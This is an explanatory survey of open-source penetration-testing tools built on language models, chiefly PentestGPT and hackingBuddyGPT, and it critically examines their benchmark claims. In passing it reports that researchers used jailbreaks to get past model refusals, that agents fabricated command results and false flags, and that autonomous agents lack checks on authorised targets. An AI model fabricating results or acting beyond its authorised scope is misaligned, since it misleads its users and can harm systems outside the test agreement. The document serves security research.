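# Open-source penetration testing tools built on language models: what they reported, who used them and what they showed about AI hacking ability

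## What these tools are and how they are tested

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Organisations commission these tests to find flaws before criminals do, and to satisfy rules such as the payment card industry's data security standard. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars and notes a worldwide shortage of security staff. Since 2023, working testers, university groups and small companies have published free tools that hand some or all of the job to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write commands and interpret their results. Prominent examples are PentestGPT, hackingBuddyGPT, CAI, PentAGI, Strix, Shannon and HexStrike AI. Many of their makers have published scores on practice targets.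 How strongly a high score suggests that AI systems can hack depends on what the practice target requires and how closely that resembles a tester's job.

### What a penetration tester does

A penetration test begins with an agreement about which systems the tester may touch and ends with a written report. According to RSI Security's *NIST's Penetration Testing Recommendations Explained*, the guide from NIST, the US standards institute, has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the technical work between planning and reporting into four stages. During reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target. Enumeration means identifying the services running on it and possible ways in, and exploitation means using a weakness to gain access. Post-exploitation covers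 what an intruder would do next, chiefly raising an ordinary account to administrator rights (privilege escalation) and moving from one machine to another (lateral movement).

Little research exists on how testers spend their days. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals, most from Central Europe. The interviewees distinguished vulnerability assessments from penetration tests. In a vulnerability assessment, one person covers many targets in two to four days with heavy automation. In a penetration test, one or two people spend five to ten days thoroughly attacking a single target, mostly by hand. Interviewees drew the boundary differently, and many penetration tests also start with an automated scan.

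A scanner runs a fixed list of checks. This works well when somebody has already described a weakness and written a check for it, but penetration testers often face software written for one client, whose weaknesses aren't in any database. For example, an online shop might accept a negative number of items in the basket and so lower the bill. Each request is well formed, so only someone who knows what a basket is for would see the fault. A tester finds such faults by forming a hypothesis about how the system behaves, trying it, and revising it when the result disagrees. Fixed rules are bad at deciding when to continue and when to give up, but Deng and colleagues describe testers making that choice constantly as they search broadly over possible entry points and then deeply along the promising ones.

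According to *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), *Understanding Hackers' Work* found that security researchers look for new vulnerabilities, while practitioners spend most of their time on known ones and on insecure configurations. A tool could therefore be useful without discovering anything new, if it picked the right known technique on an unfamiliar system.

### Copilots, agents and harnesses

A copilot suggests the next step for a human to carry out, while in an agent the model issues commands, reads the results and chooses the next step itself. The software around the model is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts, the tools the model may call, the memory and the control loop that connects them.

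Suppose a tester has put a practice website for an imaginary library on her own laptop and wants to know which version of the catalogue software it runs. The harness sends the model this goal, a description of its one tool (which fetches a page) and a record of earlier turns, which shows that the front page gave no version number. The model replies with a guess that the help page will mention the version and a request to fetch that page. The harness fetches it and adds the outcome, "page not found", to the record, which completes one turn of the loop. On the next turn, the model receives the longer record and requests the release notes instead. With a copilot, the tester would have opened the help page herself and typed in what she saw.

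Real output is much longer than this. A single network scan can produce thousands of lines, according to *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents* (Cankurt, 2026), a survey on the software-security site AppSec Santa. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the agent loses early findings once they no longer fit. Much of the engineering in a harness therefore goes into memory, in the form of summaries, task lists or a searchable database. Harnesses vary widely in size, from the basic example of hackingBuddyGPT, which has about 50 lines of code, to PentAGI, which comes with a web interface and its own database.

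A harness could also check each command against the list of systems the client has authorised. FireCompass says open-source tools generally lack such a check, though it sells automated testing and so has an interest in saying this. The omission would matter a good deal on a live network but hardly at all on a practice machine.

### From suggestions to commands

Cankurt describes three stages in the development of these tools. In 2023, copilots such as PentestGPT read scan output and proposed steps, while a human typed every command. In 2024 and 2025, agents such as hackingBuddyGPT and CAI began to run commands themselves, sometimes with a human approving each one. Systems with several specialised agents followed in 2025 and 2026. PentAGI, for instance, has separate sub-agents for research, coding, installation and attack, all under a coordinator.

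Self-executing agents are as old as copilots, although they spread later. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers in this field. The earliest, *Getting pwn'd by AI*, appeared on 24 July 2023, about three weeks before the PentestGPT paper. It already described a closed loop in which a model attempted privilege escalation on a practice Linux machine without human help.

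The newest designs contain little or no control loop of their own. Some let a general assistant run security programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for connecting language models to outside tools. HexStrike AI offers more than 150 programs this way. Others consist mainly of written instructions for a coding assistant. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes one from the Dutch security firm Hadrian, which is a folder of agents and tools that Claude Code, Codex or Cursor can run. The coding assistant supplies the model and access to a terminal, and plain files hold the prompts, the candidate findings and the decisions about them. With such designs, it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the tool rather than the assistant.

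### The practice targets

Researchers can rarely use real penetration tests to evaluate these tools, because the reports are confidential and the systems belong to clients. Instead, they use deliberately vulnerable systems, and four kinds appear repeatedly in claims about the tools.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are hacking exercises in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Security professionals train on them, and the interviewees in *Understanding Hackers' Work* said that skills carried over between the tasks and their jobs, although specialists in industrial systems found the tasks shallow. Many CTF collections include cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering, which belong more to security research than to penetration testing. More fundamentally, a CTF task always has a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness, so a tester has to know when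 to stop looking.

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, published a benchmark of 104 vulnerable web applications, each containing a hidden flag. It commissioned several testing firms to write original tasks and kept them confidential until release. Peng and colleagues class the benchmark with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which one isolated program typically runs one service. Deng and colleagues report that most XBOW tasks take one to three steps. A good score is evidence that a tool can recognise and exploit common web flaws, but it is little evidence that the tool can plan a long attack and no evidence that it can attack a network.

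Hack The Box (HTB) is a commercial training platform of deliberately vulnerable machines, graded by difficulty. A player starts with no access and tries to gain full control of a complete operating system, usually with several services running, so the early steps have to set up the later ones. HTB is limited as a scientific test because each exercise covers only one machine. The company also does not publish build instructions, so outsiders cannot reproduce a machine exactly, and players have posted solutions to many of the machines online.

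Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a practice Windows network. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and most corporate networks rely on it. The version of GOAD used in the studies discussed here has five hosts in three domains (groups of machines and accounts under common administration). Deng and colleagues estimate that attackers have to chain five to ten steps across machines, and they consider GOAD the closest of the current benchmarks to a realistic company network. It leaves out social engineering (deceiving employees) and time pressure. It also lacks an authoritative list of its weaknesses, as Happe and Cito point out in their benchmark review, so an evaluator can count the hosts and accounts an agent took over but cannot calculate what share of the flaws it found.

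Nearly all of this testing leaves out parts of a real penetration test. None of the benchmarks in Happe and Cito's review had a live opponent who notices and responds to the attack, and most had no employees who log in, make mistakes and leave openings at particular hours. Crashing a real server closes off that route of attack and may harm the client, whereas a practice machine just restarts. Counting flags or captured hosts also doesn't measure the final phase of the job, which is writing a report that the client can act on. Deng and colleagues therefore treat benchmark results as measures of specific technical skills and do not use them to predict real-world effectiveness.

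### How to read a score

Two tools can attempt the same 104 tasks under quite different conditions. In black-box testing, the tester sees only what the system shows to outsiders, while in white-box testing the tester also has the source code. Scores also depend on the number of attempts, since a language model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@2 is the share solved in at least one of two. Deng and colleagues compared existing tools and reported the best result from three trials, which is at least as high as a typical single trial would give.

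Memorization is a harder problem. Public tasks and their solutions end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer it has seen. Peng and colleagues cite an extreme case from EnIGMA, a research agent for CTF tasks. In 38.4 percent of its runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an older task collection, the model made up command results instead of using real ones, and some of these made-up results included remembered flags. XBOW put marker strings into its tasks so that developers can detect them in training data, but the markers cannot keep a published task secret.

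Tools can also report false flags. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source tools on XBOW tasks, eight did so at least once, for example by mistaking encoded text for the real flag. A benchmark catches this error immediately because the grader checks the reported flag against the correct string. Tests for a client have no such string, and a tool may stop early after mistaking a failure for a success.

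### How many tools, and who makes them

Cankurt counted "39+" open-source projects in April 2026. Hadrian's *The AI offensive security boom* (2026) gives 70 as of March, probably mainly because it uses a broader definition. Hadrian includes aids for analysing compiled programs, language models without safety restrictions, and frameworks for attacking language models. Cankurt's catalogue has no category for the last two.

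Neither figure is a count of penetration-testing agents. The classes in Cankurt's summary table add up to 32, not 39. The missing seven may be projects that the article mentions outside the catalogue, or one class may have been counted twice. Seven of the 32 are entries in a competition to find and repair software flaws, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Four more are listed under "vulnerability discovery", and Cankurt describes two of these as assistants that leave the work to a human. That leaves 21, including PentestGPT, which Cankurt also describes as a tool that advises while a human acts.

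Hadrian's dates are inconsistent. The article places more than 65 of the launches within eighteen months of GPT-4's release in spring 2023, yet it includes a tool from November 2025 in the same boom. Academic reviewers count far fewer tools. Deng and colleagues found 28 candidate systems from 2023 to 2025 and kept ten, after excluding those that detect weaknesses without exploiting them and commercial systems without published details. A few dozen tools probably fit a strict definition, and the number has grown quickly from almost nothing.

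The makers of these tools have different incentives, though the tools are often all called practitioner-built. University groups built many of the smaller research prototypes and PentestGPT, which came from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. These groups need publishable results, and a paper that introduces a system usually reports that it outperforms its rivals. Deng and colleagues' study, for example, introduces the second version of PentestGPT. Happe and Cito's benchmark review likewise covers three papers from Happe's own group.

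Several of the most visible projects come from companies. Alias Robotics makes CAI and Keygraph makes Shannon, and a free tool with a high score is good advertising for a firm that sells services. XBOW has a further stake because its competitors now use its benchmark to measure their own tools. Raptor, by contrast, comes from five named security specialists, and some smaller tools come from developers known only by a pseudonym. Both groups stand to gain mainly reputation, and they are under less pressure than companies to publish any measurements.

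The people who count and rank the tools have interests too. Hadrian sells continuous security testing and argues in its article that periodic testing is becoming obsolete. Cankurt spent eight years selling application-security products and now declares independence from all vendors. Cankurt ran none of the tools in the survey.

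## PentestGPT: from a human typing commands to an autonomous agent

PentestGPT began in 2023 as a copilot and has since become an autonomous agent. The name covers three programs: the copilot, a research agent that its developers call version 2, and a public release that runs on top of a commercial coding assistant. Gelei Deng and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University led the original work, with co-authors in Singapore, Australia and Austria. One co-author, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, also worked at Alias Robotics, which makes CAI.

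The tool first appeared in *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an August preprint. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the final paper under the same title at the USENIX Security Symposium a year later. A few counts changed between the two versions, and the tool's best-known claim depends on which count you use.

### How far chatbots got in 2023

The team first measured what ordinary chatbots could do without a harness. They chose 13 practice machines, seven easy, four medium and two hard, from Hack The Box and from VulnHub, a site that offers vulnerable machines for download. Earlier benchmarks recorded only whether an attack succeeded. To credit partial progress, the team divided the standard solution for each machine into steps, 182 in total, such as finding out which network services a machine offers or exploiting a particular weakness. Three certified penetration testers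 independently attempted the machines and wrote up their solutions, and the team adjusted the list of steps for machines that had more than one solution.

The chatbots could not run commands, so certified testers ran them. A tester described the target to the model, carried out whatever it proposed and typed the result back in. The testers had to follow the instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake, so that the score would reflect the model's knowledge and not their own. There were two exceptions. When the model proposed an operation in a graphical program, the tester used expert knowledge to perform it and described each step in words. When a command failed only because its syntax belonged to an older version of a tool, the tester corrected it. Both exceptions helped the models slightly, but the models also had to work without automatic vulnerability scanners, which might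 have found weaknesses for them.

In the preprint, Deng and colleagues describe running each model five times on each machine, for 195 runs in all. They counted a sub-task as complete if the model completed it in any of the five runs.

In the final paper, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 completed 42 of the 182 sub-tasks, Google's Bard 50 and GPT-4 95. GPT-3.5 solved one machine, Bard two and GPT-4 five (four easy and one medium). No model solved either of the two hard machines, and GPT-4 completed only ten of their 34 sub-tasks. The hard machines contain services that look vulnerable but offer no way in, and standard attack programs cannot reproduce their solutions. All three models completed nine of the twelve sub-tasks that involved scanning for network services. GPT-4 completed only five of the 18 that required reading source code, although Deng and colleagues list code analysis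 among the models' strengths.

The team also recorded why runs failed, often noting more than one cause per run. The most common cause, with 74 cases, was lost context, meaning the model no longer had access to an earlier finding it needed. GPT-4 could take in 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, depending on the version, and a long test easily exceeded that. False commands were next, with 55 cases. The model often picked a suitable program but gave it the wrong settings, and sometimes named a program that did not exist. Dead ends accounted for 45 cases, misread scan results for 40, misread source code for 37 and the inability to write a working exploit for 34. GPT-4, the stronger model, still had trouble writing exploits, with 15 such cases compared with 18 of lost context.

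The models also tended to continue with whatever the conversation had mentioned last. They kept working on one service until they had nothing more to suggest, whereas a human tester weighs several openings. Their most common unnecessary suggestion was brute-force password guessing, which came up 235 times. GPT-4 suggested it more often than the other two models did. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from incident reports, which often mention password guessing.

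### Three modules and a task tree

The design of PentestGPT follows from these failures. It copies the division of labour in a testing team, where a lead tester tracks the overall plan and gives individual jobs to others, who don't need to know the whole plan. It splits the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model.

The reasoning module has the lead tester's role. It maintains the Pentesting Task Tree, a record of what the test has covered and what remains. Formally, the tree is a pair (N, A). N is a set of nodes with one root, and every other node has exactly one parent. A gives each node a set of named values, such as a status or a finding. In practice, the tree is an indented list that the harness includes in the prompt. For the imaginary library's practice server, it could look like this:

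```
1. Find the services on the server (done: web server, file server)
2. Examine the file server
   2.1 Check whether it admits guests (done: yes)
   2.2 List the files guests can see (done: three pages)
3. Examine the web server
   3.1 List its public pages (to do)
   3.2 Find its software version (to do)
```

When a new result arrives, the reasoning module first rewrites the tree to include it. It then checks that only the leaves, the lowest entries on each branch, have changed, because a single action should not alter the plan above them. If anything else has changed, the model has probably made an error, so the module has the model redo the tree. The module then lists the open leaves, here 3.1 and 3.2, and passes on the one the model rates most likely to advance the test.

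The tree addresses lost context because a finding from the first hour is still there in the fifth. Choosing among all the open leaves addresses the tendency to pursue the latest topic. In the example, if 3.1 turned up the same three pages as 2.2, both results would appear in one short list, and the model could notice that the two servers share their files. Something similar happened on a VulnHub machine called Hackable II. GPT-4 on its own found a weakness in the file service but never connected it with the web service that displayed the same files. PentestGPT examined both services first, noticed the overlap and solved the machine.

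The generation module turns the chosen sub-task into instructions the tester can follow. It opens a fresh conversation for each sub-task so that information from the rest of the test does not interfere with the model's answer. To prevent false commands, it first expands the sub-task into detailed steps, taking into account which programs are available, and then writes the exact command or describes which buttons to click.

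The parsing module shortens long inputs before they reach the other two. It handles four kinds of text: the user's wishes, output from security programs, raw web pages and source code. The user has to say which kind each input is. Users can also question the reasoning module about its plan without changing the tree, or correct the tree themselves.

The design does not add to the model's knowledge of vulnerabilities, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore does little when a run fails because the model cannot write a working exploit, and it gave no great advantage on the hard machines.

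### What the headline gains compare

Deng and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2024 paper that PentestGPT completed 228.6 percent more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5, and in the introduction that it completed 58.6 percent more than GPT-4. In their results, plain GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks and plain GPT-4 completed 95, so these percentages imply totals of about 138 and 151 for PentestGPT. The evaluation charts show the following numbers of machines and sub-tasks for each configuration:

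| Configuration | Machines solved (of 13) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 in the chart, 95 in the results table |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4, no parsing module | 6 | 115 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4, no generation module | 5 | 100 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4, no reasoning module | 4 | 74 |

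Both headline figures come from the same 138 sub-tasks. The 228.6 percent figure compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone, so it combines the effects of the harness and a much better model. When PentestGPT ran on GPT-3.5, it completed eight more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 alone, a gain of 19 percent.

The 58.6 percent figure compares GPT-4 with and without the harness, but it uses an old count. In the preprint, Deng and colleagues credited GPT-4 alone with 87 completed sub-tasks, and PentestGPT's 138 is 58.6 percent more than that. The final paper lists 95 in the results table but still shows 87 in the chart. Against 95, the gain is 45 percent. The newer count also reduces PentestGPT's reported lead over GPT-4 on medium machines from 111 percent more sub-tasks to 90 percent. The harness raised GPT-4 from five machines to eight and, by the newer count, from 95 sub-tasks to 138.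 This is still a substantial improvement, and much larger than the one for GPT-3.5, though it came with the help of a human who typed every command.

The last three rows of the table come from an ablation study, in which the team switched off one module at a time. Without the reasoning module, PentestGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone, because the extra text from the generation module crowded out the context. Without the generation module, it did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone. So neither the tree nor the careful writing of commands helped much without the other. Deng and colleagues call the loss from removing the parsing module slight and credit GPT-4's 32,000-token window, but PentestGPT completed 23 fewer sub-tasks and two fewer machines without that module.

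### Trials on live machines and in a competition

The team then tried PentestGPT with GPT-4 on ten machines that were active on Hack The Box at the time, five easy and five medium. Deng and colleagues report in the introduction that it solved four of the ten at a total cost of 131.50 US dollars. The individual results support a count of five solved machines, four easy and one medium, although the total row gives six. The reported average cost of 21.90 dollars per target is the total cost divided by six. Dividing by five gives 26.30 dollars per solved machine.

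A machine counted as solved if any of five runs succeeded. The tool succeeded in 17 of its 50 runs, so it would have solved three or four machines on average with a single attempt at each. The five machines it solved included the four that human players had solved most often.

The second trial used picoMini, a 2021 capture-the-flag competition from Carnegie Mellon University and a group called redpwn. PentestGPT solved nine of 21 challenges, which would have placed it 24th among the 248 teams on the original scoreboard. The paper again gives inconsistent numbers, with a score of 1,500 points out of 4,200 in the introduction and 1,400 in the evaluation. The nine solved challenges add up to 1,400 points, and all 21 to 5,600. PentestGPT had five attempts at each challenge and solved two of the nine only once. With a single attempt at each, it would have earned about 720 points on average. Deng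 and colleagues defend the five attempts by saying that competitions allow repeated tries, which is reasonable, but the ranking reflects the tool's best performance.

Memorised solutions could have helped the models in some of these tests. To guard against this, the team asked the models whether they knew the machines and said it had used machines launched after 2021. Asking the models is a weak check, because a model may reproduce a solution without recognising the machine's name. In 2026, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the 13 machines in the benchmark are retired and have public walkthroughs, which may inflate scores. The active Hack The Box machines are therefore better evidence, although there were only ten.

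PentestGPT kept some of the chatbots' weaknesses. It still recommended guessing passwords before looking for vulnerabilities, and it could not interpret images. In one case, it collected names from a target but did not explain how to turn them into a list of likely passwords, a step a human tester might have taken. OpenAI's models also refused some requests, and the team used jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) to get answers. A later user could get different results from the same tool if those jailbreaks no longer worked.

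### Removing the human

Deng and colleagues planned for full automation early on. Their preprint presents PentestGPT as one component of a future system called MALISM, which would let people without security expertise test a wide range of targets. The copilot was unsuitable for this because its user had to be able to run a security program and report what it did.

By February 2026, the README in a copy of the PentestGPT project described a program that solves challenges by itself and displays each step as it works. It covers web flaws, cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics, attacks on compiled programs and privilege escalation, which are similar to the categories of a hacking competition. A website under the name PentestGPT calls this release "Agentic v1.0" and contrasts it with the legacy version, which needed manual input at every step. The new program runs from reconnaissance to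 capturing a flag with minimal human intervention, and users can save a session and resume it later.

The agent runs inside Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer, with more than 20 security tools installed. This isolation protects the user's machine from a bad command, but it protects the target less. The copilot's user could refuse a command that might crash a server or reach a system outside the agreement, whereas the agent runs commands without step-by-step guidance.

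Two versions of PentestGPT are called 1.0. "Agentic v1.0" is newer than the copilot, which the researchers call version 1.0 when they compare it with version 2, the agent from their 2026 study. They put version 2's code in Excalibur, an anonymous repository for peer review, so the agent's scores may not apply to the public release.

### Why agents fail, according to the version 2 study

Before designing version 2, Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five published tools. Two researchers classified the causes separately, then settled their disagreements. In 42 percent of the failures, the agent had a sensible idea but lacked the right program, used it incorrectly or misread its output. Deng and colleagues call these capability gaps and expect ordinary engineering to fix them. To test this, they gave the original PentestGPT better documentation for its tools, and its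 score on the XBOW benchmark rose from 27 to 38 percent.

The other 58 percent were complexity barriers, in which the agent had working tools but lost earlier findings, stayed on one path for too long, kept gathering information without acting on it, or completed several stages but failed to connect them. Capability gaps accounted for 68 percent of failures on XBOW, where tasks are short. Complexity barriers accounted for 79 percent on the GOAD network, where an attack takes many steps.

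Deng and colleagues attribute the complexity barriers to the agents' inability to tell how hard a path is while they are on it. An agent that cannot tell whether three steps remain or thirty has no good basis for deciding whether to continue. Human testers judge difficulty from experience, and version 2 tries to do so with a formula, supported by better tools and an external memory.

### Typed tools and external memory

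Version 2 gives the model 38 security programs through typed interfaces, which work like forms with fixed fields. A page-fetching tool, for example, might have fields for an address and a time limit in seconds. If the model enters a word instead of a number for the time limit, the harness rejects the request before running anything. Results come back in fixed fields too, so the model does not have to search pages of output for the important line. Each interface also specifies what must be true before the tool runs and what should be true afterwards.

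The harness has "skills" that combine several individual tools and switch to an alternative if one fails. It can also look up tool manuals, known vulnerabilities and general descriptions of techniques in a library. The library excludes competition solutions and Hack The Box walkthroughs so that the agent cannot look up the answers to the benchmark. This exclusion does not affect what the underlying models learned in training.

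The memory is a database outside the conversation. It stores hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a timestamp and a link to the step that produced it. When the agent works on one part of the test, the harness supplies the relevant facts, the path that led there and short summaries of the alternatives, but not the full history.

Deng and colleagues decided how much text to supply by testing models on 50 instructions with varying amounts of earlier output. Accuracy was 94 percent when the context window was at most 40 percent full, 78 percent when it was 60 percent full, and 61 percent when it was 80 percent full, so they set 40 percent as the ideal limit. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older than the models in the main evaluation. Newer models may tolerate more.

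### The Task Difficulty Index

The planner keeps a tree of possible attacks and calculates a Task Difficulty Index (TDI) for the branches it considers:

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- H, the horizon, is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
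- E, the evidence confidence, is the average strength of the evidence along the branch. Proven access scores 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with an available exploit 0.8, a plausible hypothesis 0.5 and a speculative one 0.3.
- C, the context load, is the share of the model's context window already in use.
- S is the success rate on the branch so far, with a correction for small numbers. In its usual form, the correction adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, so that three failures in a row give 1/5, or 0.2, instead of zero.

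If the index is above 0.6, the agent explores by gathering more information. If it is below 0.3, the agent exploits the weakness it has found. Between the two, the language model chooses based on all the values.

Suppose a branch is far from finished (H = 0.8), with only plausible evidence (E = 0.5), a moderately full context (C = 0.3) and three past failures (S = 0.2). The index is 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.61, so the agent explores. Another branch is nearly finished (H = 0.2) and has strong evidence (E = 0.9), with C = 0.4 and S = 0.5. Its index is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.27, so the agent exploits.

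Rescaling H is reasonable because, in a pilot study of 50 runs, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average but ranked branches fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But rescaling can make a branch appear easier when nothing about it has changed. If three branches need an estimated 4, 12 and 14 steps, the 12-step branch has H = 0.8. If the agent then discovers a fourth branch that needs 24 steps, the 12-step branch's H falls to 0.4. In the first example above, this would lower the index from 0.61 to 0.49, and the model would make the decision instead of the formula.

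The planner also abandons a branch if its index is above 0.8 after three attempts. By the published formula, this should be rare. After three failures, even a branch with the longest horizon and the weakest evidence has an index of 0.67 + 0.2C, which exceeds 0.8 only when the context is more than 65 percent full. Further failures lower that figure, but only to 45 percent, which is still above the 40 percent limit. Yet version 2 abandoned an average of 4.2 branches per machine. Either the context often grew well beyond the intended size, or the program calculates the index somewhat differently from the formula.

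To decide which branch to work on next, the planner uses a rule from the mathematics of gambling on several slot machines, where a player has to balance the best machine so far against those hardly tried:

score = promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × TDI

N is the total number of actions so far, and n is the number on this branch. Promise starts as the model's estimate of the chance of success. After each action, it becomes 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times a score for the result, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A promise of 0.6 drops to 0.45 after one failure and to about 0.35 after two.

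The middle term gives a larger bonus to branches the agent has tried less often. After 20 actions, a branch tried ten times gets a bonus of 0.77, and a branch tried twice gets 1.73. The 0.96 difference exceeds the maximum difficulty penalty of 0.5, so difficulty matters mostly when the agent is choosing between branches it has tried about equally often.

### Version 2's results

Deng and colleagues tested version 2 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. It scored highest on XBOW with Claude Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, reaching 91 percent in the best of three trials and 89 percent on average. It gained full control of 12 of the 13 machines in the 2023 benchmark and took over four of the five GOAD hosts. With the same set of models, the best of the four older tools in the comparison scored 61 percent on XBOW, gained full control of nine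 machines and took over two hosts.

With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the authors also added the components one by one.

| Configuration | XBOW (%) | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line and simple prompts | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| With typed tools | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| With typed tools and planner | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| With typed tools, planner and memory | 85 | 12 | 4 |

Typed tools helped most on the short XBOW tasks and not at all on GOAD, as one would expect from the two types of failure. The planner and the memory each added one GOAD host. One host out of five is weak evidence for either, though the full system compromised the same four hosts in all three trials. In the first row, a bare command line did about as well as the original PentestGPT with the same model.

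The study provides less evidence for the difficulty index itself. The table adds the index and the tree search at the same time, so the gain could come largely from the tree search. In a separate, more direct test on 30 validation runs, the agent completed 73.8 percent of sub-tasks with the difficulty penalty in the selection rule and 68.4 percent without it. The researchers chose the size of the penalty using those same runs, so the real benefit may be smaller. Moderate changes to the weights and thresholds moved the result by about three points at most, which suggests that the exact formula is not critical.

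Deng and colleagues also state that difficulty assessment cut complexity barriers from 58 to 27 percent while capability gaps stayed the same. These figures make sense only as shares of the original failed runs, which would mean that about 31 percent of those runs now succeed. Shares of all failures must add up to 100 percent, so one could not fall while the other stayed the same.

The agent's behaviour did change as intended. On the 13 machines, the original PentestGPT explored 3.2 branches on average and went 12.4 steps deep before changing course. Version 2 explored 7.8 branches and changed course after 5.1 steps. The paper's example is Falafel, one of the hard machines. Both versions obtained scrambled passwords from its database. The original tried to crack them and failed 47 times without trying another approach. In version 2, the failures raised the index, and the agent looked for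 other ways to log in and found the relevant weakness in its reference library.

PlayerTwo, the one machine that version 2 did not solve, runs a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the service, failed three times and abandoned the branch, as its rules required. The index cannot distinguish a hard path from one that requires a new idea, because both produce failures and long estimates. A decoy service that looks convincingly vulnerable could also mislead the agent, and it cannot continue a plan across sessions over several weeks.

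The reported median cost with GPT-5.2 was 0.18 dollars for an XBOW task, 4.20 dollars for a machine and 28.50 dollars for GOAD, which took about three hours. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported total of 2,760 dollars for the whole comparison. At these rates, version 2 would account for about 1,830 dollars, leaving about 930 dollars for four other tools that made a similar number of calls to the models. The cheaper runs without extended reasoning may explain part of the difference.

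For their real-world trial, Deng and colleagues entered version 2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in Hack The Box's Season 8, a competition held from May to August 2025. It ranked among the top 100 of 8,036 active participants and solved 10 of 13 new machines: all eight easy and medium ones and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top category, "insane". Solutions are not published until a season ends, so the agent is unlikely to have relied on memorised walkthroughs, which makes this the study's most convincing result. "Real-world" is a generous term, however, because these were still practice machines. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agent may be ready for typical company systems, but eight single machines are limited evidence for that. On GOAD, the closest substitute for a company network, the agent found a route to the most important server but ran out of tokens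 before completing it.

### The August 2026 form

The public release now relies on general coding assistants for much of its work. An entry in the code history of PentestGPT's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models* describes a new option to choose between Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The same sequence of stages can run on either one, and a translation layer converts Codex's output into the format the rest of the program uses. A newer README lists both assistants as prerequisites for running the tool locally, and the Docker version includes them.

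Claude Code or Codex now runs the commands and reads the results, while PentestGPT supplies the stages, the security tools and the record of progress. As with other tools built on such assistants, it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to PentestGPT and how much to the assistant, and the score could change whenever Anthropic or OpenAI updates its product.

The dependence on outside models also requires upkeep. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (August 2026), the developers last checked the tool's list of models against the web in June. A built-in test contacts every configured model and shows which ones respond. By default, the tool also sends anonymous usage data to an outside monitoring service, including the type of target, the session's length, the tools it ran and whether it found a flag. It does not send command output, credentials or the flags themselves, and users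 can switch the reporting off. A tester working under a confidentiality agreement would need to check this before starting, since the client may not want to disclose even the type of target.

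## hackingBuddyGPT, Cochise and AutoPentest: small tools that run their own commands

The first PentestGPT needed a person to type every command. hackingBuddyGPT runs its own commands, and its authors later built Cochise on a similar loop to attack a whole Windows network. AutoPentest, by a single developer in the Netherlands, attacks Hack The Box machines. All three are research programs, and their scores are modest compared with later tools. But they can record every command they send, so outsiders can check much of what their authors claim.

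### The loop in hackingBuddyGPT

hackingBuddyGPT comes from TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. According to the HackingBuddyGPT project page, it began when Andreas Happe spent a rainy weekend wondering whether language models could hack systems. Happe's GitHub profile describes a software developer who gradually became a penetration tester for web applications and has led the Vienna chapter of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for web security. Other academics and professional testers joined him. In 2024, the project also won a place in a funding and mentoring programme run by GitHub, a code-hosting company that belongs to Microsoft, as TU Wien announced in TU Wien Informatics' *HackingBuddyGPT Snatches a Seat in This Year's GitHub Accelerator Program* (2024).

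The tool's main task is privilege escalation on Linux. It starts with the username and password of an ordinary account on a practice machine and tries to become root, the administrator with unlimited rights. It uses the basic agent loop but only lets the model run a command or try a username and password. The harness carries out each action over SSH, a standard way of controlling another computer remotely, and stops when the model becomes root or uses up a fixed number of rounds.

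The basic example takes about 50 lines of code because the project's libraries handle the connections, the logging and the round limit. A tester who wants to try a new idea therefore has little to write. The team extended the tool to Windows with 18 lines of code, since the model could already write Windows commands.

Unlike in PentestGPT's trials, nobody corrects the model's commands. When a command fails, the model has to work out why from the error message. A score for hackingBuddyGPT therefore also measures how well the model can operate the programs it chooses.

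### Twelve Linux machines and a human tester

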